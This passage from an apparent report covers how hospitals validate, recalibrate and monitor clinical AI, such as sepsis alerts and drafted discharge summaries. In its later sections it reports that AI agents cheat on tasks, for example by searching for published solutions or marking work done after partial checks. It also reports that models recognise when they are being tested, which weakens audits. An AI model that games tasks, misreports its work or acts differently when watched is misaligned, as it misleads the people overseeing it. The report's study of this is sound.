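Net benefit also assumes that each true alert helps. Epic's first model at Michigan had a net benefit of about 0.004 at t = 10% by the usual count. If only the 183 patients whose treatment was late count as true alerts, it falls to about −0.015. The lower figure is probably closer to what the hospital gained, though it is a little too low, since an alert about a patient already on antibiotics takes less time to dismiss than a false alert.

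*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that Stanford Hospital tested its electronic health record supplier's deterioration score on 6,232 of its own patients and set the alert threshold at 65 out of 100. At that threshold, positive predictive value and sensitivity were both about 20%, so about four in five alerts were false and the alert missed about four in five of the events it was meant to predict. The alert could still be worthwhile because it led to a brief structured discussion between nurse and physician.

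The developer can recommend a starting threshold and say whether it can differ between wards. The hospital has to find out how many alerts to expect per day and how many staff are free to answer them.

### Recalibrate the scores

If the predicted risks are wrong, a hospital can often correct them without rebuilding the model. It estimates the calibration intercept and slope from its own patients' data, then uses them to adjust each new prediction.

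*Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes two versions of recalibration. The simpler one estimates only the intercept and leaves the slope at 1, while the other estimates both the intercept and the slope.

*External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* adjusted only the model's intercept at two hospitals. The intercept fell by 1.5 at the first and 1.3 at the second, so the original model had overstated the odds about 4.5-fold and 3.7-fold. At the second hospital, the slope was already 1.00, and a Hosmer-Lemeshow test found no clear misfit after the adjustment. At the first, the slope was 0.72 and some misfit remained, so that hospital probably needed to correct the slope too. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test is outdated, but the slopes suggest the same conclusion.

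Correcting only the intercept suits a hospital with little data because it requires estimating just one number. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* compared several ways to update a model and concluded that this method may be simple and useful. A model built only on the target group's data was more variable in some settings.

Recalibration normally leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so a hospital that flags the 5% with the highest scores will still flag the same patients. But if the hospital flags patients above a stated risk, such as 10%, the number of alerts may jump or drop on the day of the change, and staff need a warning.

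Local retraining, which Epic offers for its second sepsis model, goes further by updating the model's own parameters, which can change the ranking. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than Epic had reported, so there may be room for improvement. But all four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had retrained the model, so their results can't show how much retraining helped. No other hospital has tested the retrained model, so the hospital has to leave some patients' data out of the retraining and test the model on that data.

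To do any of this, the hospital needs the developer to give it access to the scores and a way to apply the correction. Only the hospital has the outcomes needed to calculate the correction.

### Launch in stages

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps Mayo Clinic follows to introduce the radiology algorithms it builds. In a limited first phase, Mayo checks that the right images reach the algorithm and that processing is fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then use it in their normal work. If it proves safe and useful, Mayo usually releases it at one site before extending it to others. Most of these algorithms outline organs or process images, so their errors are easier to see than those of a sepsis alert, but the same steps would suit an alert.

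The first weeks of live use provide evidence of how people respond to the model, which a silent trial could not. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists overrides, acceptances and later actions among what to record. For a sepsis alert, a hospital would also want to record the time to first antibiotics and some measure of what nurses put off to answer false alarms.

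A hospital that can't launch a model on every ward at once could choose the order of the wards at random. The wards still waiting would then serve as a comparison group, which gives better evidence than comparing the same ward before and after the launch. The result would be imprecise with only a handful of wards, but the hospital would be staggering the launch anyway.

### Monitor the model

Developers often leave surveillance after deployment to hospitals. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for it.

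The easiest check is whether the model is running. Mayo's team counts the runs of each of its 17 algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. This monitoring revealed three problems that accuracy figures would not have shown. For two algorithms, the count fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in technical systems had cut off the images. The third problem appeared as a sudden rise in use, which the team traced to one new user who was reviewing the wrong algorithm's results.

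A hospital must also find out when a model's inputs change. Mayo's software raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that a change of laboratory provider can also make an algorithm less effective. The people who plan such changes need to tell the people who oversee the model.

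Checks on accuracy are slower because they need outcomes. A hospital can't score a prediction of 30-day readmission until the 30 days are over, and it may wrongly count a patient who returns to a different hospital as not readmitted. Dolin and colleagues argue for statistical tests that need few confirmed outcomes and have known error rates. Tests of inputs alone can't establish whether accuracy has changed, because accuracy can fall while the inputs look normal, and inputs can change harmlessly. They are most useful as a signal to check outcomes early.

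Once outcomes arrive, a control chart helps separate a real decline from bad luck. One type, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total of the evidence for a decline. Suppose 20% of alerts have been correct and the hospital wants to notice a fall to 10%. The total starts at zero and never goes below it. Each false alert adds about 0.118, the natural logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, and each correct alert subtracts about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.2 ÷ 0.1. The total tends to fall back toward zero while 20% of alerts are correct, and to rise if only 10% are. If the hospital investigates whenever the total reaches 3, a run of 26 false alerts starting from zero would trigger an investigation.

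A real fall to 10% would typically take several dozen alerts to detect. At San Diego's rate of about 235 alerts a month, that would take a few weeks at most, but a hospital with 20 a month might need several months. A lower limit would detect the fall sooner but cause more needless investigations. Risk-adjusted versions also account for how sick each patient was.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes these charts for AI "judges" that grade the output of other clinical AI. The charts would track how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases. Disagreement may rise because the judge has changed, or because the clinical system or the patients have. The same is true of a sepsis alert, so a signal on the chart should start an investigation into what changed.

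Separate charts for each subgroup would produce more false signals and take longer to detect real ones. A small hospital may do better to review subgroups once a year, using all the data it has collected.

A new version of the model needs its own test, because the old version's figures and thresholds may no longer apply. The developer has to tell the hospital when the version changes. The hospital can then run the new version silently beside the old one, or keep the old one running in the background after the switch, as the four health systems did.

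### Judge a model whose alerts change treatment

The silent trial may be the hospital's last chance to measure the model's accuracy before clinicians' responses to the alerts change the outcomes, so its results are worth keeping as a baseline.

*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) examines how to measure a model's performance fairly once its alerts are in use. A hospital could pause the response to the alerts, but might then have to find other work for a dedicated team. It could instead evaluate the model only on patients who received no intervention, but most of them have low scores. Statistical weighting can often correct for such selection, but it fails when a fixed threshold determines who gets the intervention, as it usually does with alerts.

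A randomised trial avoids the problem, because its control group shows what happens without the intervention. Pooling both groups brings the bias back. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so if half the patients get the intervention, only about a quarter of the pooled figure comes from pairs in which both patients were untreated. Chen and colleagues propose reweighting the treated patients to resemble untreated ones. In their tests on synthetic and real data, this picked the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone. But a hospital needs a trial to use this method.

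A hospital could also keep a permanent hold-out set, a share of patients whose care the model never influences. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this is difficult for some medical models. A hospital that believes its alert saves lives will not want to withhold it, and the team in Cleveland ended its sepsis trial for that reason. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests setting aside a limited batch of cases at regular intervals to test whether the predictions are changing outcomes. The hospital would then at least know when to distrust its accuracy figures.

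Most hospitals will probably do none of this. They can still track whether patients with sepsis get antibiotics sooner, whether patients without sepsis get more unnecessary antibiotics, and how many patients die. These figures are weak evidence of what caused a change, but they measure what the hospital wants to change.

### Set the conditions for stopping

For a sepsis alert, a hospital might agree in advance to pause and investigate if:

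- the share of correct alerts stays below t over 200 alerts
- alerts stop for a day, or double for three days
- staff report serious harm that the alert may have contributed to
- the developer changes the model without notice

These limits are illustrative. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes similar triggers for review: a crossed limit on a control chart, the return of a known failure, or a report of serious harm.

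It also warns that switching off a tool may remove a safeguard, and advises checking the fallback before the tool goes live. If nurses stopped screening for sepsis manually when the hospital introduced the alert, someone has to know how to restart the manual screening. Mayo had an easy fallback for one of the two algorithms that had stopped running, which outlined the prostate for radiotherapy. Another model already did this, so the team retired the old one.

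The developer can explain how to disable a model and which other functions use its score, but the hospital has to name someone with the authority to disable it, including at weekends. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* cites interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum". The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) treats the end of a product's life as a separate phase and includes questions for vendors and sample contract language. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice, so hospitals have few examples to learn from.

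### What the work costs

Published costs are scarce. *Hidden labor* describes monitoring as a recurring service that needs its own staff time. At UW Health, it involves dashboards, a multidisciplinary committee, weekly reviews and checks on whether staff use the licences the hospital pays for. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that health systems include validation, monitoring and oversight in the cost of a tool, along with the vendor's bill.

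At a sepsis prevalence of 2%, estimating the share of correct alerts to within 5 points requires reviewing roughly 186 alerts, which would take a clinician about 47 hours at 15 minutes per chart. Estimating sensitivity to within 10 points also requires looking for cases the model missed. Reviewing all 4,650 admissions by hand would take over 1,100 hours, or about seven months of one person's work. Hospitals therefore use automated definitions of sepsis for most patients and check a sample by hand.

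Monitoring can also save staff time. When Mayo's algorithm for outlining arteries in the head and neck failed, specialists had to start from scratch, and the median turnaround was 44 minutes instead of 19. Finding and fixing such failures saves some of that extra time.

Hospitals can limit the work by choosing which models to oversee. UW Health's committee covers models that affect clinical care, including predictions of length of stay, but leaves out purely financial ones. It also doesn't necessarily review an FDA-approved device that the hospital can't modify and whose performance is well established.

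### Testing for hospitals too small to test alone

A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and a sepsis prevalence of 2% sees 40 sepsis cases a year. It would need more than two years to collect 93 cases, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Ten such hospitals together would need less than three months.

Small hospitals could work together without sharing patient records. Wong and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and combined only the results. Small hospitals could do the same if one of them, or a university, wrote the definitions and the code. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* examines a shared monitoring service, but it is a feasibility study done on computers, not in live care. Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* says that validation may take place at any level from a single practice to an Integrated Care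 System, a regional partnership of health services. US hospitals could organise through a state hospital association or a larger neighbouring hospital.

Hospitals that pool their data can estimate how well a model ranks patients, how early it warns and whether it fails in a subgroup. A small hospital could not establish any of these alone. But a pooled average can hide a hospital where the model does badly, so the group should also publish each hospital's results. Each hospital would still need its own threshold.

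Each small hospital would still have to confirm that its data reach the model correctly, count its alerts, and review enough of them to see how many are right. That takes a few weeks of part-time work, which is more realistic than a full validation. Contracts that forbid hospitals from sharing results would be an obstacle.

### Who can supply what

| Decision | Information it needs | Who can supply it |
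|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Training patients, definition and timing of the outcome, inputs that reflect clinicians' orders | Developer |
| Adopt | Accuracy at similar hospitals before clinicians act | Developer, or hospitals that have tested the model |
| Adopt | Accuracy on its own patients, and staff free to answer alerts | Hospital |
| Configure | Suggested threshold, and options to silence, recalibrate or retrain | Developer |
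| Configure | Risk at which staff would act, alerts per day, share of alerts that are correct, calibration intercept and slope | Hospital |
| Monitor | Notice of new versions and of faults found elsewhere | Developer |
| Monitor | Run counts, changes in inputs, outcomes, and effects on treatment | Hospital |
| Monitor | Accuracy in small subgroups | Large hospitals, or groups of hospitals testing together |
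| Switch off | How to disable the model, and what else uses its score | Developer |
| Switch off | Limits agreed in advance, reports of harm, and a working fallback | Hospital |

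## What does this imply for organisations that deploy general-purpose AI?

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, especially large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions. A hospital might use one to draft discharge summaries or answer clinicians' questions. The hospital still needs the developer to tell it what it can't find out itself, and it still has to measure the rest. But it has to test more than the model, because how well a drafting tool works also depends on its instructions, the records the software feeds in, and the physician who checks the draft.

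### From a risk score to a drafted summary

A discharge summary describes a patient's hospital stay for their next doctor. A typical drafting tool collects notes, test results and medication lists from the patient's record and adds a prompt, the written instructions for the task. It sends these to a language model, often on another company's computers, and gets back a draft, which a physician edits and signs.

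A sepsis score predicts one event, so the hospital can check it by waiting to see whether the patient develops sepsis. A draft summary can contain several errors at once, such as giving the wrong dose of a blood thinner or failing to mention a pending biopsy. Later events don't reliably reveal these errors, so someone has to compare the draft with the chart, and two physicians may disagree about whether a missing detail matters. Answers to clinical questions are even harder to score because nobody can list in advance what clinicians will ask.

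The hospital also has no alert threshold to adjust. It can change the prompt, but the effect is hard to predict. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises, each under three prompts. Many models cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Telling them not to, and warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under the stricter instructions. These exercises are very different from writing discharge summaries, so the percentages don't apply there. Still, a hospital that adds "include nothing that is absent from the record" to its prompt should check that the wording helps with the model it uses.

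The software around the model matters as much as the model itself. If a draft omits an allergy, the model may have left it out, or the software may never have retrieved the allergy list. The physician sees the same error either way, but the first is a problem for the model's developer and the second for whoever connected the tool to the record. The hospital needs a log of exactly what the software sent to the model to determine which occurred.

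Control over updates also differs. Some organisations kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after the second came out, which was probably a mistake, but the decision was theirs. When a language model runs on its developer's computers, the developer decides when to change or retire it, so a deployer's test results from last month may no longer apply to the model in use.

### Measured error rates

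The Regulatory Review cites studies estimating that language models in clinical decision support hallucinate, or make up statements, at rates of 8% to 20%. This range is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know what the researchers counted, because the same model can have a low rate per sentence and a high rate per document.

In a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of notes that a language model had drafted from consultations, and judged 1.47% of the sentences to be hallucinations. If such errors fell at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so the true share would be lower, but still far above 1.47%.

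In a more useful comparison, also published in 2025, Christopher Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, asked physicians to review summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. The model's summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the physicians' summaries. Reviewers rated the overall quality about the same and the potential for harm as low for both, though higher for the model's summaries.

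The physicians averaged 1.82 errors, so a hospital that demands error-free drafts is holding the tool to a standard its own staff don't meet. A fairer question is whether physicians produce better or worse summaries when they edit a draft than when they write alone. Neither study answers this. Both also tested models from the GPT-4 generation, which are now well out of date, and current models may make fewer errors. A hospital therefore has reason to run its own comparison instead of relying on either figure.

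It is unclear how many hospitals do this. According to the American Medical Association, as cited by The Regulatory Review, two thirds of clinicians now use AI in their work, but that figure covers all kinds of AI. The surveys by Nong, Chang and their colleagues covered local testing of predictive models, and a hospital that has tested its sepsis alert may never have checked an AI-drafted summary.

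### What 300 clean summaries prove

Suppose a hospital reviews 300 drafts against the patients' charts and finds no serious error. If a share p of all drafts contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of drafts reviewed.

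| Drafts reviewed, no serious error found | True rate could be as high as | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 hours |

At a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year, a rate of 1% would mean 100 summaries a year with a serious error. The true rate may well be much lower, but 300 drafts without a serious error are too few to show that.

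The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 70%, the bound rises to about 1.4%. It also assumes that the 300 drafts are a random sample of those the tool will write. If only 30 of them concern dialysis patients, the bound for those patients alone is nearly 10%. And if the developer replaces the model, the hospital strictly has to start counting again, though it could reasonably begin with a smaller sample weighted towards difficult cases.

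Hospitals can reduce the work of checking drafts by using a second language model to screen them. They would first need to measure how many errors the screening model misses on drafts that physicians have already checked. Once it is in use, they would need to keep checking a random sample of the drafts it passes.

### Which source attributes carry over

ONC applied HTI-1's source attributes to generative tools as well as risk scores, but most of the nine categories make sense for a language model only if they describe the finished tool.

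| Category | For a language model | What a deployer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Needs changing | The exact model version, who wrote the prompt, and what the tool produces |
| Purpose | Needs changing | The purpose of the tool, since the model has no single purpose |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | Carries over | Forbidden uses and known failures |
| Development details and input features | Mostly fails | Which parts of the record the software sends to the model |
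| Process to ensure fairness | Needs changing | Whether drafts change when only the patient's race, sex or language changes |
| External validation process | Carries over for the tool | Who tested the same version and prompt elsewhere, and on which patients |
| Quantitative measures of performance | Needs changing | Serious errors and omissions per document, beside physicians' own rate |
| Ongoing maintenance | Carries over | Who reviews drafts after launch, and the error rate at this hospital |
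| Update and continued validation schedule | Carries over and matters more | Notice before a change, and time to test the new version |

The category on development details fails for language models because hospitals used it to compare a model's training data with their own patients, as they could for a sepsis model. A language model learns from an enormous mixture of text, and even with a complete list of the sources, a hospital could not tell whether the tool can summarise a dialysis patient's stay. A hospital learns far more from knowing what the model is given each time it is used. If the software sends only the last three days of notes, a physician can guess what a summary of a two-week stay will leave out.

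Performance measures need the most work. For a sepsis alert, ONC could let developers choose among familiar statistics such as sensitivity and positive predictive value. AI-drafted text has no measure as well established, so two suppliers could both report a "2% error rate" and mean different things. A usable entry would have to define a serious error, give the number of documents reviewed, state whether reviewers looked for omissions as well as false statements, and report how often two reviewers agreed. Checking for omissions takes longer because the reviewer has to read the chart as well as verify the draft.

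Completing the form would also take more than one company. The language model's developer knows the version and the update schedule, the supplier of the drafting tool usually knows the prompt and the inputs, and the hospital knows its own error rate. HTI-1 made the company that supplied the certified software responsible for the whole form. That company may have had to ask the language model's developer for answers that the rule did not require the developer to give.

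### What deployers receive now

Leading developers release each major model with a system card, a long document that describes how they tested it. System cards can be more candid than anything Epic's customers received about the first sepsis model. But they cover general capabilities and dangerous behaviour in much more depth than any particular job, so a hospital usually won't find an error rate on discharge summaries.

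These cards also leave out information that would help a reader interpret the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, the model's internal state showed that it was aware of being tested and that this awareness was connected to something it did. The card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A deployer can therefore tell that the audit results may be unreliable, but not how far to discount them.

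Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, size, input and output formats, maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation must also give readers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the minimum contents don't include a measure of accuracy. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, provides a standard form for the documentation.

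The documentation goes to "downstream providers", the companies that build a model into their own products. A hospital that buys a finished drafting tool is normally a deployer under the Act, so it has to ask its supplier, which receives the documentation. A hospital that connects a language model to its own records may count as a downstream provider and could ask the developer directly. A US hospital can request the documents in a contract.

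Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose publicly. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the measure changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team replaced some indicators and made others stricter. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

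A hospital shouldn't choose a model by its total score on this index. Thirty-four of the indicators concern the resources that went into the model, including water use and the company's organisation chart. Others are close to what a hospital needs:

- a change log, and a protocol for naming and retiring versions
- the default system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the developer adds before the user's own
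- quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, so that customers may get a slightly different model from the one the developer tested
- train-test overlap, the extent to which the training data contained the test questions

No company adequately disclosed whether its model's training data overlapped with the test data. If a model has already seen the questions in a medical exam, its score is weak evidence of how well it will answer new ones. A sepsis model tested on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data has a similar problem, but its buyer at least knows where the test patients came from.

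Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies scored zero on basic model information, such as size and architecture. These details matter to researchers but probably not much to a hospital, which would learn more from a change log with dates.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest. Their customers may be able to get information by asking for it, or these companies may have less to hide from competitors. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice also scored slightly higher, mostly because they disclosed more about areas like usage policies. Signing was voluntary, so more open companies may have been more willing to sign, and the gap doesn't show that the Code made any of them more transparent.

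### What capability scores leave out

Some deployers now use language models as agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools instead of only writing text. In a hospital, an agent might reconcile two medication lists or file a referral. But it could mark the lists as reconciled after checking only half of the entries.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a model from the same family released in the same month. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, gives 4.1% for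 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A deployer could not have inferred these rates from capability scores, because a capability test typically records whether the agent passed but not how. In the cybersecurity exercises that Kouremetis describes, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average under the ordinary prompt but solved only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, cheating inflated the score as much as fivefold. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark without an audit for cheating.

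Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it hard for a hospital to judge whether the scenarios resemble its own work. The rates are a good reason to prefer one model over another for a first trial, but they don't reliably estimate how often an agent would mishandle a medication list. Outside testers can also miss cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a language model to check each run for signs of cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

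### Loosening review in stages

Utah's prescribing pilots show one way to move from checking everything to checking a sample. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with physician review in three stages. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's description of these stages.

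| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. (Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third.)

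A hospital could copy two strengths of this design. The company has to produce a measured result before anyone relaxes the review, and someone outside the company decides whether to relax it. Nolla has also made the task much easier to check, because its system can only choose from treatments approved in advance and doesn't handle oral medicines or severe acne. Reviewers can count how often they agree or disagree with its choices, which would be harder with a free-text summary.

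A sample of 100 patients is small, though. If none of them has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be up to 3%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but it would not be for blood thinners. If physicians agree with the AI in exactly 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may also agree too readily, as clinicians did with biased predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

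Sampling in the third stage would detect a problem slowly. Suppose the system issues 500 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are wrong. A 10% sample contains 50 prescriptions, and there is about a 60% chance that none of them is wrong. The rule that physicians review every side effect helps only with errors that patients notice.

In an earlier pilot with the company Legion, for renewing psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce sets a stricter standard as review loosens. It requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, which physicians check before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. The system must also refer the case to a clinician if it detects suicidality, pregnancy or other listed dangers. In a broader renewal pilot with the company Doctronic, reviewers not only count disagreements but also score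 how risky each one is, according to the department's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Scoring risk seems essential for a drafting tool, because most disagreements will be about style but a few could injure someone.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such designs turn human review from a continuous check into an occasional one. This is true, but it is also intended, because a tool saves physicians little time if they must fully review every case. The objection is strongest where conditions change after the early stages. A hospital that copies the Utah design should return to full review whenever the model, the prompt or the type of patient changes, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

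An organisation with state approval may still need federal permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### Standard disclosure or testing?

One argument for standard disclosure is that a thousand organisations may use the same language model, and each would otherwise have to negotiate for the same facts. The Regulatory Review proposes keeping HTI-1's categories but making the entries machine-readable, with version numbers, so that hospital committees could check them continuously through a standard software connection. This approach suits language models better than it suited sepsis scores. A committee could set its systems to raise an alert whenever the version number changes, so nobody would have to open a page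 of attributes during a busy clinic.

Some facts are also available only from the developer. A hospital can't tell from the tool's drafts that the developer has switched to a quantized model, or that another customer has caught the tool confusing two similar drug names.

However, a disclosure about a language model is less relevant to the tool a deployer actually uses than a disclosure about a sepsis model is. Epic's stated AUROC was misleading at Michigan, but it did measure the prediction of sepsis in hospital patients. A language model's score on medical exam questions does not measure how it performs with the hospital's own prompt and records. The sepsis case also showed that a developer can fill in a form honestly and still omit the decisive fact, because nobody has measured it yet. Open-ended tasks involve more of these unmeasured facts, and a longer form would not list them all.

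Local testing can also give a model far fewer clues that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which makes test results a weaker guide to real use. If a hospital runs real charts through the real tool and hides the drafts from staff, as in a silent trial, the model receives almost the same input as in ordinary use. This works for drafting summaries but is harder for an agent that can send orders, because the hospital must block the orders during the trial and the agent may encounter the block.

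Outside evaluators can find problems that forms and local tests tend to miss. According to InternetUA, most public safety data on AI models come from the developers' own evaluations, and developers decide which results to emphasise. A hospital can't realistically run 20 models through 25 scenarios to see which cheat. It is also unlikely to observe a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but an evaluator can set up situations that provoke it.

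On balance, the evidence favours using outside evaluations to choose which models to try, and local testing to decide whether to use a tool for a particular job. Disclosure matters most for a few facts that testing can't supply: the exact version, notice of changes, what data the supplier sends and keeps, and serious failures reported by other customers. This list is much shorter than 31 attributes or 100 indicators, and a supplier would find it harder to refuse. Local testing is still difficult for small organisations, because 75 hours of expert review is a lot for a clinic with four doctors. They would have to share tests, as small hospitals might for sepsis models, and the shared results are useful only if they all use the same version and nearly the same prompt.

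### Where the clinical evidence does not transfer

The statistics used to evaluate risk scores transfer least to general-purpose AI. AUROC, calibration and alert thresholds require a numerical prediction and an outcome to compare it with, and a drafted summary has neither. They still apply if a deployer uses a language model to produce a score or a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient's notes mention a fall.

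General-purpose AI tools could have the same timing fault as Epic's first sepsis model, though studies of sepsis models can't show how common it is in these tools. For example, a hospital might test a tool for drafting discharge summaries on old records that already contain the physician's own account of the stay. The tool could score well by copying that account, then do much worse on the day of discharge, when nobody has written one. As with sepsis models, the hospital can avoid this by testing the tool with only the information that would have been in the record at the time of use.

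Evidence about clinicians' reliance on AI may not apply to general-purpose AI either. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians saw a diagnosis and accepted or rejected it. A physician editing an AI-written draft has to notice what is missing, which may well be harder, but also knows the patient, which should help.

Drift has different causes in language models than in predictive models. A sepsis model stays the same while patients and record-keeping change, whereas a language model's developer can change the model, and staff can change what they use it for. A tool introduced to summarise hospital stays may end up answering questions about drug doses, without any decision by the committee that approved it. Run counts and input checks might not reveal this change in use, so somebody has to read a sample of the requests.

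Outside health care, the balance between disclosure and testing may shift. Hospitals have detailed records and many employees qualified to judge an answer. A shop that uses a chatbot for customer complaints may have neither, and would depend more on its supplier and outside evaluators. A software company has one advantage over a hospital, because it can run automatic tests on much of the code a model writes and get results within minutes.

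Few other industries have anything like Medicare's payment rule for certified software, so their deployers have to get disclosures by contract or do without. They may have more bargaining power than hospitals, though, because a hospital takes years to replace its record system, while a company whose tool works with several language models can sometimes switch in days if it is willing to repeat its tests.
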